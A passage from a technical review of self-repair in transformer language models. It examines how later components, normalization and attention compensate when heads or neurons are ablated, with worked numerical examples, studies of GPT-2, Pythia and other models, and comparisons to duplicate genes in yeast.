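Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026) offer another explanation, based on the training data, in *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*. They argue that text contains several independent clues to the same underlying facts, such as its topic, and that training produces separate but overlapping components to detect each clue. They trained one model on sequences from an artificial grammar with nested structure, and another on sequences in which each token depended only on the few before it. Only the first model developed the Hydra effect, and it did so more strongly than the natural-language model OLMo-1B. The compensation appeared in the deeper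 layers early in training but was mainly in the middle layers by the end.

The experiment is good evidence that the data matter, but the accompanying theorem fits the measurements less well. Under its assumptions, removing one of two overlapping components leaves the correct token's expected score at least as high as before. McGrath and colleagues and Rushing and Nanda both found that ablation usually still lowers that score.

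### Larger and newer models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, repeated the accounting on the IOI task in GPT-2 XL, Llama 3.1 8B and several sizes of the Pythia and OPT models. When they ablated the ten heads that contributed most to the right name in GPT-2 XL, the model restored 0.97 logits. Of this, 0.51 came from other heads and MLP layers contributing more. Another 0.32 came from copy-suppression heads, which normally reduce the score of a name the model is already predicting. Normalization accounted for the rest.

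Comparing models of different sizes requires removing a similar amount from each. Gupta and colleagues therefore chose the number of heads separately for each Pythia model, aiming to remove about 0.8 logits of direct contribution, and tested the result on 2,000 new prompts. The percentages below follow from their averages:

| Pythia model | Direct contribution removed | Total effect | Share restored | Net change in other heads | Extra loss with responding heads held fixed |
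|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% | +0.17 | 0.15 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% | +1.11 | 0.10 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% | +0.75 | 0.38 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% | +0.09 | 0.84 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% | +0.07 | 0.11 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% | +0.07 | 0.30 |

In the three smaller models, later layers restored more than the ablated heads had contributed, so on average the models favoured the right name slightly more than before. In the three larger models, later layers restored less than half of the heads' contribution. A study that ablated these heads would therefore find no harm in Pythia-1B but most of their contribution missing in Pythia-12B.

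The last two columns show that a small net change can hide substantial compensation. "Other heads" excludes the ablated heads and the copy-suppression heads. In the 2.8B model, the changes in the remaining heads' direct effects added up to only 0.09. But when Gupta and colleagues held the 19 heads with the strongest helpful responses at their normal output, the loss grew by 0.84, so those responses had been reducing the loss. Opposing changes in other heads may have cancelled part of their contribution to the sum, a possibility Gupta and colleagues leave to future work. The extra loss also includes any effect the 19 heads had through later layers.

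Holding heads fixed can also give too low an estimate. In the 1B model, one head was responsible for most of the helpful response, but holding it fixed had an effect of only 0.10. Holding the two copy-suppression heads fixed as well raised the effect to 0.82, about the whole amount removed, apparently because those heads had made up for the blocked head.

The comparison is too limited to show that compensation fades as models grow. It covers one task and one trained model of each size, and the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model still restored a substantial amount when Gupta and colleagues ablated its heads. The 32% in Pythia-6.9B and the 70% in Chinchilla also can't be compared directly, because the tasks differ. The Pythia study removed heads and measured a logit difference, while the Chinchilla study removed whole layers and measured the score of a single token.

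Gupta and colleagues also found compensation when they damaged heads without removing them. They stored the weights of ten heads in Pythia-410M at very low precision, using deliberately poor settings. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the output fell by only 0.54, so the rest of the model restored about 68% of the lost contribution.

### Where the measurement fails

Measuring a component's direct effect assumes that what it writes reaches the output unchanged. That is reasonable for the last few layers but risky for early ones. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) found that the assumption clearly failed in a four-layer model. Six heads in the third layer consistently removed most of what one first-layer head had written. On average, the six heads cancelled about 61% of the first-layer head's apparent contribution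 to the choice between the model's two leading tokens.

Janiak and colleagues then wrote prompts on which the first-layer head seemed important, such as "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model completes with "bottom". The head's direct effect favoured "bottom" over "top". But this effect stayed about the same when they replaced the head's input with unrelated text, so the head could not have been using the prompt to choose the word. Four other heads with large direct effects did change when given unrelated text. Ablating the first-layer head would remove both its output and most of the later erasure of that output, so the procedure would measure restoration of a contribution that the head never really made. Janiak and colleagues recommend checking for this with patching and with prompts that have different right answers.

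The opposite error is to miss a real connection. Oskin examined pairs of components in the middle of a network, where one reads what the other writes. The connections showed a correlation of −0.02 when scored through the output vocabulary, which suggests no link, but 0.28 when scored by what the reading layer responds to. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that output-based scoring has biased the search for compensation, and that researchers have found compensating components only in late layers because direct effects are a poor guide elsewhere.

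A tuned lens does not solve this problem because, as *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) points out, it compensates for the changes that later layers will make. To measure compensation, we need to separate what a component itself writes from those changes.

Averaging can also hide differences between prompts. Suppose a head contributes 2.0 on each of two prompts, and later layers restore nothing on the first and 2.8 on the second. The average restoration is 70%, but neither prompt shows partial repair. The ablation does its full damage on the first prompt, and the model does better without the head on the second. Plotting the direct effect against the total effect for each prompt would show this.

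Percentages also become meaningless when the direct effect is close to zero. Suppose later layers restore 1.0 of a direct effect of 2.0 on one prompt, and on another they shift by 0.05 after a direct effect of 0.01 is removed. The percentages are 50% and 500%, which average 275%. Dividing the total restored by the total removed instead gives 1.05/2.01, or 52%.

Rushing and Nanda ran into this problem when expressing restoration as a fraction of the direct effect. For one estimate, they kept only the tokens with the largest direct effects and limited each percentage to between 0 and 100. The limits stop a few tokens from dominating but also hide overshoot and breakage, and they advise treating the result as a rough indication. Gupta and colleagues instead divide average restoration by average contribution removed. This ratio is more stable, but the values for individual prompts, in logits,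 are still needed alongside it to show whether the model restored a similar share each time.

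## Ruling out side effects of the edit itself

Some of the measured restoration has causes other than a later component taking over. Removing a component usually reduces the norm of the residual stream, and the final normalization then scales up what remains. Attention can also shift to another position that carries the same information. Both effects make the component's contribution look smaller than it is. An edit can also push the network into a state it never reaches on real text, and the resulting damage can make a component look more important than it is.

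### Normalization enlarges what is left

The final normalization divides the stream by a number proportional to its length. Let S be this divisor in the intact run, and S′ the divisor after a researcher sets one component to zero. If every later component keeps its output, and leaving aside fixed bias terms, then:

logit after removal = (S / S′) × (intact logit − direct effect)

With an unchanged divisor, the logit would fall by exactly the direct effect. Normalization therefore restores:

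(S / S′ − 1) × (intact logit − direct effect)

Suppose the right token has a logit of 10, measured relative to the average token, and a head contributes 0.5 of it. If removing the head shrinks the normalization divisor by 2%, the new logit is 9.5 / 0.98 = 9.69. The logit has fallen by 0.31 instead of 0.5, so normalization has restored 39% of the direct effect even though no later component changed its output.

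The same 2% change in scale has much less effect on a logit difference. If the right answer leads the wrong one by 3.0 and the head contributes 0.5 to that lead, ablating the head leaves a lead of 2.5, which normalization raises to 2.5 / 0.98 = 2.55. This restores only about 10% of the head's contribution.

To see why the stream usually shrinks, let a be the component's write and r the rest of the stream. Removing a lowers the squared length by:

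|a + r|² − |r|² = |a|² + 2(a · r)

This is positive unless the rest of the stream points strongly against the component. Rushing and Nanda suggest the shrinkage is larger when a head strongly predicts the right token, because other components are probably also predicting it and writing in similar directions.

They checked this on one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, using the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Zero ablation reduced the divisor on all of these tokens, mean ablation on 98.75% and resample ablation on 90.66%. Mean and resample ablation replace the head's output with another one, which can restore some of the lost length.

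In this model, attention and MLP layers run in parallel, so only the final normalization comes after a last-layer head. Zero-ablating one such head still sometimes raised the correct token's logit when the head had been supporting that token.

### How much of the repair comes from normalization

Three runs separate normalization from the response of later components:

1. Ablate the component, and hold all later components and the divisor at their intact values. The output falls by the direct effect.
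2. Repeat the ablation, but let the divisor change. Any recovery relative to run 1 comes from normalization.
3. Let everything respond. Any further recovery comes mainly from later components.

In the example above, the first two runs give logits of 9.5 and 9.69. If the third gives 9.8, the model has restored 0.3 in total, but later components account for only about 0.11 of it.

Rushing and Nanda calculated that normalization restores up to about 30% of a head's direct effect. In one place they describe this as 30% of self-repair, which is also the usual estimate, but the two percentages can differ a lot. If a model restores 60% of a head's direct effect, and normalization alone restores 30% of the direct effect, then normalization explains half of the self-repair.

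The 30% also depends on the limits they put on each token's percentage. They note that it may partly reflect how often normalization restored more than the whole direct effect, so it should not be used to correct another study's results. In the GPT-2 XL experiment by Gupta and colleagues, normalization accounted for about 14% of the restoration. This share may be lower partly because they measured a logit difference.

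*Every Ablation Is a Dose* reports a much smaller role for rescaling in a different kind of edit. The experiment gave one or two important neurons the values they take on a matched statement with the opposite truth value, or pushed them further in that direction. It then measured how much a later neuron's contribution to the model's true-or-false verdict changed. For the three later neurons audited, one in each of three models, rescaling could explain at most 4.5% of the change. In half of the comparisons, it would have moved the contribution in the direction opposite to the observed change. Rescaling also cannot explain why the later neurons went from opposing the verdict to supporting it, because multiplying by a positive number does not change a sign.

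This result doesn't contradict the larger estimates, because swapping an activation replaces one write to the residual stream with another that may be just as large. The stream therefore may not shrink. The paper limits the result to swaps and keeps a frozen divisor as the control for deletions.

Gong and colleagues tested that control on deletions. They recorded the divisor of every normalization layer in GPT-2 small, not just the final one, and reused these values in the ablated runs. Before the ablations, they confirmed that replaying the recorded values in an intact run changed the logits by no more than 0.001.

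They then ranked heads by how much each head's ablation effect grew after the name movers were removed. When they froze the normalization divisors, the chance that a known backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head rose from 94.1% to 98.3%. The backups kept about 81% of their growth, while average growth among the other heads fell from about zero to below zero. Normalization had therefore somewhat increased the measured growth of the backups, but it had also increased that of the other heads.

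### GPT-2 without normalization

Removing normalization from the model also removes the rescaling. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, replaced the changing divisors in GPT-2 with fixed averages, one normalization layer at a time, and trained the model further after each replacement. On a filtered sample of general text, the resulting models had a cross-entropy loss only 0.03 to 0.10 higher than the best comparison model of the same size.

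They calculated each head's direct effect in GPT-2 small twice, first with the normalization divisor held at its intact value, and then with the head's output subtracted from the final stream and the divisor recalculated. The average gap between the two results was 49% of the average size of the recalculated effect. The gap was zero in the model without normalization, as the algebra requires, and 58% in a control model that had the same further training but kept its normalization.

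No later component can respond in this comparison, so the gap comes entirely from rescaling. But the gap is an average of absolute differences, so it includes cases where rescaling added to the loss as well as cases where rescaling offset it.

Freezing the divisor can also hide real computation. Baroni and colleagues ablated three "confidence neurons" in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Medium. These neurons have large outputs that affect all logits about equally, and earlier work suggested that they regulate the model's confidence by changing the divisor. Ablating them made the original model's predictions worse but had no effect in the model without normalization. A researcher who froze the divisor would probably conclude that these neurons do nothing. It is therefore better to report the effect both with the divisor free and with it frozen.

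The models without normalization would also allow a cleaner test of self-repair, because any recovery after an ablation would have to come from attention and MLP layers. The further training also changed the models in other ways, such as making their predictions more confident, so the result might not carry over exactly to the original GPT-2.

Attribution patching uses gradients to approximate activation patching without a separate run for each component. Removing normalization did not make this approximation more accurate, and Baroni and colleagues conclude that the errors probably come from other nonlinear parts of the transformer.

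### Attention moves to a duplicate

The softmax in each attention head is one such part. A head gives every position a score, and softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Lowering one position's score therefore raises the weights of the others.

Suppose a head reads three positions with scores of 4, 4 and 0. The first two carry the same information, which is worth 1 to the output, and the third carries nothing:

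| Edit | Attention weights | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.495, 0.495, 0.009 | 0.991 |
| Block attention to position 1 | 0, 0.982, 0.018 | 0.982 |
| Block attention to position 2 | 0.982, 0, 0.018 | 0.982 |
| Block attention to both | 0, 0, 1 | 0 |
| Delete what position 1 supplies, with the other weights held fixed | 0, 0.495, 0.009 | 0.495 |

Blocking either position alone lowers the output by about 0.01, but blocking both lowers it by 0.99. When one position is blocked, the same head reads the other copy, so no backup head is involved. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) call this attention self-repair in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*.

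Gradients miss the positions for the same reason. Let g be how much the output rises per unit of weight on a position. The output's sensitivity to the score of position j is:

weight of j × sum over other positions k of [weight of k × (g of j − g of k)]

For position 1, the term for position 2 is zero because both have the same g. The term for position 3 is 0.009 × 1, so the sensitivity is 0.495 × 0.009, or about 0.004. The output's sensitivity to the weight itself is 1.

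This problem arises when a researcher blocks attention to a position, or edits an earlier component that influences where a later head attends. It doesn't arise when a researcher replaces a head's whole output, because the replacement happens after the softmax and so can't redistribute that head's attention.

Edin and colleagues looked for attention self-repair among the 1% of attention weights that mattered most to the output. They counted a case if at least two positions had weights above 0.01 and nearly the same effect per unit of weight. They found such cases in every input, with an average of 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. In these cases, ablating the two largest scores together had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. Because they selected cases that met the conditions for self-repair, the experiment shows that it is common, but not how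 much it distorts a typical ablation study.

Their correction changes how gradients pass backwards through the model, and leaves the forward pass alone. It has three parts:

- It recalculates the softmax at a temperature of 2, which makes the weights more even. In the example above, the third position's weight rises from 0.009 to 0.063, so the gradient no longer nearly vanishes.
- It treats the normalization divisor as a constant.
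- It halves gradients where the model multiplies two quantities that both depend on the same input, because ordinary gradients would count that input's effect twice.

On a benchmark for finding circuits, the corrected gradients averaged 2.13 on a measure of how much of the model's performance the circuits recover, compared with 1.56 for the best earlier method with results on every task. On a second measure, which ignores whether a component helps or harms, the corrected gradients did about as well as earlier methods.

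These gains are weak evidence that attention self-repair matters much in practice. Edin and colleagues removed one part of the correction at a time in tests of which input words mattered. Dropping the temperature change usually made little difference, while letting the divisor vary again or dropping the halving usually did much more harm. They also call the temperature change a naive solution because it assumes that an edit always affects all the interchangeable positions together.

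A direct control is to hold the attention weights at their intact values, as in the last row of the table. But this would also erase the effect of any component that works by changing where a later head attends. For example, the heads in the IOI circuit that steer the name movers away from the repeated name would seem useless if the attention weights were frozen. Blocking the suspected duplicates together avoids this problem, but the researcher has to know which positions to block.

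### Activations that never occur naturally

Ablation can also exaggerate a component's importance by causing damage that has little to do with the component's normal work. Later layers learned to handle the activations that real text produces. If an edit produces different activations, those layers may respond in ways they otherwise never do.

Suppose a component writes 10 along one direction on every prompt. A later neuron outputs 6 minus what it reads along that direction, or zero if the result is negative, so it always outputs zero in the intact model. Setting the component's output to zero makes the neuron output 6. If the neuron's output is subtracted from the logit difference between the right and wrong answers, that difference falls by 6, even though the component carried no information about the prompt.

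The 6 logits correctly measure the effect of deleting the component, but they don't show that the component contributes 6 logits' worth of information to the task.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) constructed a similar case for an edit that resembles steering in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Their small network has three hidden neurons whose outputs add up to a score, and a positive score means class A. The third neuron is inactive on every natural input. They took the average difference between class A and class B activations and added it to the activations for a class B input, which changed the answer to A as intended. But for one of the two class B inputs, the whole score came from the third neuron. Someone watching only the output would think the edit had worked through the network's normal mechanism.

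They also measured how far three common methods move the activations of real models:

- adding an average difference between two kinds of prompt
- replacing activations with reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to break activations down into separate features
- swapping learned directions between prompts

Grant and colleagues did not test ablation, but all three kinds of edit they did test produced activations that differed from natural ones by more than natural activations differ from each other. A large shift won't affect the output if later layers are insensitive to the directions in which the activation moved. But a null result on one set of prompts does not rule out a problem, because an edit that seems harmless in one context can change the answer in another.

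One suggested check is to record whether an edit activates neurons that natural inputs leave silent. Another is to move the edited activation back into the natural range and see whether the effect remains. For learned swaps, training can also include a penalty for unnatural activations. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty reduced the shift away from natural activations without making the swaps less accurate. These methods still can't reliably distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones.

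### Zero, mean, resample or optimal ablation

Mean ablation would avoid the false effect for the component that always writes 10, because it would replace 10 with 10. But the mean can also be a value that a component never writes. For example, if a component writes 3 half the time and −3 the other half, its mean is 0.

Resample ablation uses a value that does occur, but it may not occur together with the rest of the stream. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with activations that all lie within a circle. If the circle has radius 1 and is centred on the origin, the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from its centre.

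A resampled value can also carry the wrong information. Suppose a head adds 1 to the logit difference in favour of the right answer. A value from a prompt with the opposite answer subtracts 1, so swapping it in directly lowers the difference by 2. Replacing the head's output with a neutral average would directly lower it by only 1. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* places all these replacements on one scale, according to how much of the original signal they leave or reverse.

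The choice of ablation method can change which heads researchers notice. Gong and colleagues ranked heads in intact GPT-2 small by their individual ablation effects and checked how often a known backup ranked above another head. It did so 60% of the time with zero ablation, 75% with mean ablation and 69% with resample ablation, where chance is 50%. When they instead ranked heads by how much their effects grew after the name movers were removed, all three methods gave 94% to 97%. The comparison doesn't show which method gives the most accurate effect sizes, but it suggests that conclusions about backup heads depend less on the choice than ordinary importance rankings do.

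Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation for Interpretability*, proposed replacing a component's output with the constant that gives the model the lowest average loss, so neither zero nor the mean can do better on the data used to choose it. If the loss still rises a lot, a badly chosen constant is not the cause, and the model probably needs the component's output to vary with the prompt. Later layers can still compensate for the ablation, though, and the best constant may even be one they compensate for especially well.

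The case that zero ablation overstates a component's normal contribution is strong enough that a large effect should not count as a measure of that contribution without support from another kind of ablation. The overstatement is probably most serious for early components, since many later ones read their output. It is much less clear what share of typical ablation effects comes from unnatural activations, because studies can show that an edit moved an activation without showing how much damage this did.

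Unnatural activations can also hide compensation. Suppose a head's direct effect is 2.0 and zero ablation lowers the logit difference by 1.5, so later layers seem to have restored 0.5. If later components also lowered the logit difference by 0.8 because they responded abnormally to the unnatural residual stream, the model actually restored 1.3. If normalization supplied 0.3 of that, later components supplied 1.0, twice the apparent figure. Researchers can rarely measure these quantities separately, but repeating the experiment with other replacement values, and with the normalization divisor both free and frozen, shows how much the estimate depends on the edit.

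## Telling standing opposition from recruited backup

When later components make up for an ablated one, they may have been inactive until the ablation, or they may have been partly cancelling the component's output in the intact model and now have less to cancel. The amount restored does not distinguish the two cases, but a small ablation effect means something different in each. If later components always cancel 70% of what a head writes, the head's net effect on the output is small even in the intact model. If they supply the missing 70% only after the head is ablated, the head contributes the full amount in the intact model, and the ablation effect understates its contribution.

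### Duplicate genes in yeast

Li, Yuan and Zhang (2010), in *The Cellular Robustness by Genetic Redundancy in Budding Yeast*, examined about 500 pairs of duplicate yeast genes and concluded that duplicates can compensate for each other's loss only if their functions overlap. When one gene is missing, the other may already make enough protein for both, or the cell may start making more of the remaining gene's protein. Kafri and colleagues argued in 2005, based on measurements of gene activity, that some duplicates respond in the second way.

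DeLuna, Springer and colleagues (2010), in *Need-Based Up-Regulation of Protein Levels in Response to Deletion*, tested this by attaching a fluorescent tag to one protein of each pair. They grew cells with and without the partner gene in the same well, under identical conditions, and compared their brightness. In rich medium, 29 of about 200 proteins changed significantly when the partner was missing. Of these, 23 increased, by a median factor of 1.7, and six decreased.

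Most duplicates showed no detectable response, including many that do buffer their partners. In a nutrient-poor medium, DeLuna and colleagues measured genes from pairs where deleting both did much more harm than the two single deletions would predict. Only half of these genes responded to the loss of their partner. The others presumably compensated for the loss at their normal level.

Whether a gene responded also depended on whether the cell needed its function. Cells without one lysine-making enzyme produced more of its duplicate, but stopped when the researchers added lysine to the medium. The trigger in this case seems to be a shortage of lysine rather than the missing enzyme itself. Two other proteins responded only under osmotic stress. A test under the wrong conditions would have missed all three responses, and a test for backup heads could fail in the same way on prompts that don't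 require the behaviour.

Compensation between duplicate genes is often incomplete or absent. *Duplicated ribosomal protein paralogs promote alternative translation and drug resistance* (2022) examined five pairs of ribosomal genes. Deleting one copy usually lowered the total messenger RNA from the pair, so the other copy did not fully make up the loss. *PARPAL* (2025) describes pairs in which one protein depends on the other and is impaired without it. Some later components in a neural network similarly perform worse after an ablation.

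One pair of sugar-processing enzymes does not fit neatly into either category. The enzyme Hxk2 helps repress the gene for its duplicate, Hxk1, so deleting Hxk2 makes cells produce more Hxk1. The extra Hxk1 appears only after the deletion, but the repression that the deletion removes was already there. Some backup heads in GPT-2 small seem to work similarly.

### Copy suppression

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) gave the first clear mechanism for self-repair through standing opposition in *Copy Suppression*. They studied L10H7, one of the two negative name movers in GPT-2 small, on general web text. On the prompt "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" again. L10H7 attends to "love" in the prompt and lowers that word's score, which helps the right answer, "war".

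The head's weights support this description. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, attending to a token puts it among the ten tokens whose scores the head lowers most. Removing everything the head does except copy suppression left 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions.

L10H7 is therefore active on ordinary text, with or without ablation. On the IOI task, it partly suppresses the name movers' prediction, so it writes less against the correct name when they are ablated. L10H7 and the other negative name mover, L11H10, accounted for 39% of the self-repair among later heads.

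When the name movers copy a name, the negative heads attend to that name more and the backup heads attend to it less. Removing the name movers reverses both changes, so the negative heads suppress the name less and the backup heads copy it more. As with Hxk2 and Hxk1, the main component, while active, seems to inhibit the backup.

The backup heads also seem to respond to a different signal. McDougall and colleagues removed the correct name's output direction from what the name movers and L10H7 write, kept the rest, and passed the result to the later heads. This made little difference to how much most backup heads contributed. Whatever suppresses these heads therefore seems to lie mainly in the rest of that output. It could be a signal that copying is done, as Rushing and Nanda proposed.

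### Putting ablations on a dose scale

A standard ablation study compares the intact model with the same model after a component is removed. This comparison cannot show whether a later component responds gradually or switches on at some threshold. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* adds intermediate levels of ablation, using four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that judge statements true or false. Each true statement has a false partner that differs only in the fact it asserts. In each model, one or two "core" neurons account for 53% to 57% of the verdict.

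Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 3 on one statement and 1 on its partner. The midpoint m is 2. The contrast Δ is the partner's value minus the statement's own, 1 − 3 = −2. Replacing the activation with a value v then gives a dose of:

λ(v) = 2(m − v) / Δ

| Value given to the neuron | Dose | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | +1 | Intact |
| 2 | 0 | No information about which statement it is |
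| 1 | −1 | Full reversal, with the partner's value |
| 0 | −2 | Zero ablation |

Zero ablation pushes the neuron's signal past full reversal here, instead of only removing it. If the two activations had been 3 and −3, the same edit would have given a dose of 0.

Mean ablation gives an average dose close to 0 when the reference set has equal numbers of true and false statements. But the dose can be very large for a pair with a small contrast, and the researchers measured doses as large as 5.1. Resampling from other true and false statements gives a dose near +1 or −1, depending on the kind of statement drawn. These methods therefore give different prompts different doses, which the researcher doesn't choose.

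### Measuring a later component at each dose

The graded test nests one edit inside another:

1. Set the core neuron to a chosen dose on both statements. At a dose of 0.5 in the example, this means 2.5 on the first statement and 1.5 on its partner.
2. Run the partner statement with the core at this dose, and save the later component's activation.
3. Run the first statement with the core at this dose, once as it is and once with the saved activation inserted.
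4. Subtract the second result from the first. The difference is the later component's contribution, E(λ), to the margin between the right and wrong verdicts.

Both runs in step 3 contain the altered core, so the core's own loss cancels out of the comparison. Between doses of −1 and +1, the paper finds that the contribution roughly follows a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

The first term, "own", is what the component contributes without the core's signal. The slope γ is how strongly its contribution depends on that signal. The paper calls a component with a negative slope a counterweight and one with a positive slope a relay.

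For one neuron in Mistral-7B, own is −0.39 and γ is −0.40. This neuron lowers the margin by 0.79 in the intact model and by 0.39 when the core's signal is removed, so only half of its opposition depends on the core. When the signal is reversed, the neuron's effect is about zero. Across the 47 components with a clear contribution in the intact model and a clear slope, the median share that depended on the core was 39%.

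A plain ablation cannot reduce this neuron's opposition to zero. Setting the core to the same value on both statements removes the difference between them, and the line then predicts a contribution of −0.39 from the neuron. In the example above, setting the core to zero is a dose of −2 on one statement and +2 on the other, so the two cancel. Reversing the signal requires a different value for each statement, as in a swap.

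### What the fitted lines establish

The paper covers 97 components (neurons and other directions) selected because their weights promote or suppress words such as "true", "fake" and "wrong". Of these, 81 come after a core neuron and can respond to it. The paper counts 68 of the 81 as following the law, 52 as counterweights and 16 as relays. The other 13 had slopes too small or too uncertain to count.

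A component needed only a slope reliably different from zero to be included in the 68. A response can have such a slope without being a straight line, so a component that switched on at a threshold could also qualify.

The researchers tested the shape separately by fitting the lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then predicting the results at +0.5 and −0.5. The lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variance at these new doses, depending on the model.

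This is weaker evidence against a switch than it seems. Suppose a component contributes nothing until the dose falls to 0, and its contribution then rises steadily to 1.0 as the dose falls to −1. A line fitted at the three main doses would predict 0.08 at +0.5 and 0.58 at −0.5, where the true values are 0 and 0.5. The line would explain about 89% of the variance at those two doses.

Comparing the line with other curves is more informative. Joining the measured points with straight segments gave about a quarter of the line's squared error, and a quadratic curve gave about a sixth. The quadratic's better fit suggests that most of the strong responses are gradual and slightly curved, since a sharp switch at dose 0 would have favoured the segments. The responses level off beyond a dose of −1, where the line no longer applies.

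A gradual response also doesn't show that a component was opposing anything in the intact model. Another direction in Mistral-7B has a fitted own term of +0.095 and a slope of −0.093, so it contributes almost nothing in the intact model, 0.095 when the core's signal is gone, and 0.188 when the signal is reversed. The paper classes it as a counterweight, but it behaves like a backup that comes in gradually. Two more of the paper's counterweights in Mistral-7B support the right verdict by about 0.2 in the intact model.

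The weights partly predict which components will respond. Components whose input weights align with what the core writes tend to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. But this alignment does not predict whether the slope is positive or negative. It also tracks a component's contribution in the intact model about as well as it tracks the slope, so it is better evidence of a strong connection than of compensation.

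The study covers one task and measures the output at one token. Because the researchers chose components by vocabulary, the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays is not an estimate for the whole network.

### The law applied to the IOI heads

The researchers also tested the law on the IOI circuit, where other people had already chosen the heads and assigned their roles. They used the name movers L9H6 and L9H9 as the core and moved them in steps towards their values on a prompt with the two names exchanged. Ten heads of the circuit come late enough to respond:

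| Head | Role | Slope | Follows the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −0.886 | Yes |
| L11H2 | Backup | −0.127 | Yes |
| L10H2 | Backup | −0.084 | Yes |
| L11H6 | Backup | −0.058 | Yes |
| L10H0 | Name mover | −0.055 | Yes |
| L11H10 | Negative name mover | −0.035 | No |
| L11H9 | Backup | −0.018 | Yes |
| L10H10 | Backup | −0.018 | Yes |
| L10H6 | Backup | −0.012 | No |
| L10H1 | Backup | −0.004 | No |

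All seven heads that follow the law have negative slopes, and the copy-suppression head has by far the steepest. L11H10's response is curved, but it becomes nearly straight when the researchers control L10H7 along with the core. This fits McDougall and colleagues' earlier finding that ablating L10H7 often leads L11H10 to take over some of its suppression. The count of seven depends partly on the reference values used in the measurement. With the convention from the true-or-false task, all ten heads have reliable slopes.

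*Every Ablation Is a Dose* concludes that the reported backup in this circuit is the release of a coupling that was already active. This conclusion is convincing for L10H7 but less so for the backup heads. In the figures from Gong and colleagues, the eight backup heads together already favoured the right name by 0.57 in the intact model, so as a group they were not opposing that name.

The swap may also be the wrong edit for detecting backup. It changes which name the name movers copy, but they still copy names at every dose. If the backup heads respond to an absence of copying, they may hardly react to a swap but activate after a deletion. The two negative heads make up about 71% of the combined slopes in the table, but only 39% of the self-repair that McDougall and colleagues measured after ablation. One would expect this difference if deletion activates the backup heads more than a swap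 does, but it is only suggestive because the two studies differ in other ways too.

### Layers that oppose the layer before

Standing opposition also occurs between whole layers. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, measured the cosine similarity between what different layers write to the residual stream across about 100,000 tokens. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for exact opposites. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), neighbouring layers typically scored between −0.15 and −0.3. Layers further apart did not oppose each other on average.

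This alone does not show that one layer responds to the other, since both could be reacting to something earlier. To test for a response, the researchers scaled the previous layer's output between zero and twice its normal size before the next layer read it. The next layer's opposition grew almost linearly with the size of that output. When they removed the output completely, the layer that had opposed it sometimes partly replaced it by writing in the same direction, mostly in the earlier part of the network.

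Patrawala and colleagues caution that this replacement may come from a separate self-repair mechanism, and that removing a layer's whole output puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use.

The opposition is also selective. The researchers took the 50 directions that contributed most to one layer's output and calculated how the next layer would respond to a small change along each. Many responses were close to −1, which cancels the change completely, while others were around +0.5, which amplifies it by half. The researchers suggest that a layer writes several candidate features and the next layer removes the ones that don't fit the context, but they did not test this directly.

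Models learn this pattern during training. In OLMo 7B, it was absent 5% through training, visible in the middle layers by 21%, and stronger after that. Some of it could come from the leaking gates that Dam and Gopalakrishnan described, since the five families use gated MLP layers. But gates alone cannot explain it, because Phi-3 has the same gated design as Llama 2 and does not show the pattern. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that dropout may explain the absence, since both Phi-3 and GPT-2 use it.

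GPT-2 does not show opposition between neighbouring layers either, even though its self-repair is among the best documented, so self-repair does not require this pattern. Averaging over whole layers can hide a single opposing head such as L10H7, so the lack of opposition between layers does not rule out standing opposition among individual components.

### Which result would decide between the accounts

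According to the standing account, compensators already respond to the main component in the intact model, and an ablation changes only how much there is for them to respond to. In the dormant-backup account, some compensators hardly respond until the main component is gone or nearly gone. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* acknowledges that its results don't rule out such components in other settings, and that finding one would refute its account there.

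To tell the two apart, researchers could scale the main component's output down to zero in steps and measure the compensator's contribution at each step. In this made-up example, three compensators all restore exactly 1.0 when the main component is gone:

| Main component's remaining output | Standing opponent | Gradual backup | Backup with a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | −1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | −0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
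| 50% | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 25% | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 0% | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The first row identifies the standing opponent, because only that component has a negative contribution in the intact model. The second row separates the two backups, because only the gradual one responds to a small reduction. Part of the dispute is about terminology, since the gradual backup is idle in the intact model but has a standing sensitivity to the main component. Only the third pattern contradicts the standing account.

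The IOI backup heads are the best candidates for this test because researchers have already identified them and the heads they replace. The steps would have to reduce the name movers' copying to zero, which swapping one name for another never does, and the normalization divisor should stay fixed throughout. If the backup heads' response to the first small reduction predicted their response to complete removal, that would favour standing opposition. If their response stayed flat until the copying was nearly gone and then rose, they would be dormant backups.

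## Removing components in pairs and sets

Removing components one at a time will never reveal a perfectly dormant backup. Geneticists have the same problem with single deletions, so they delete genes in pairs.

### Deleting two genes

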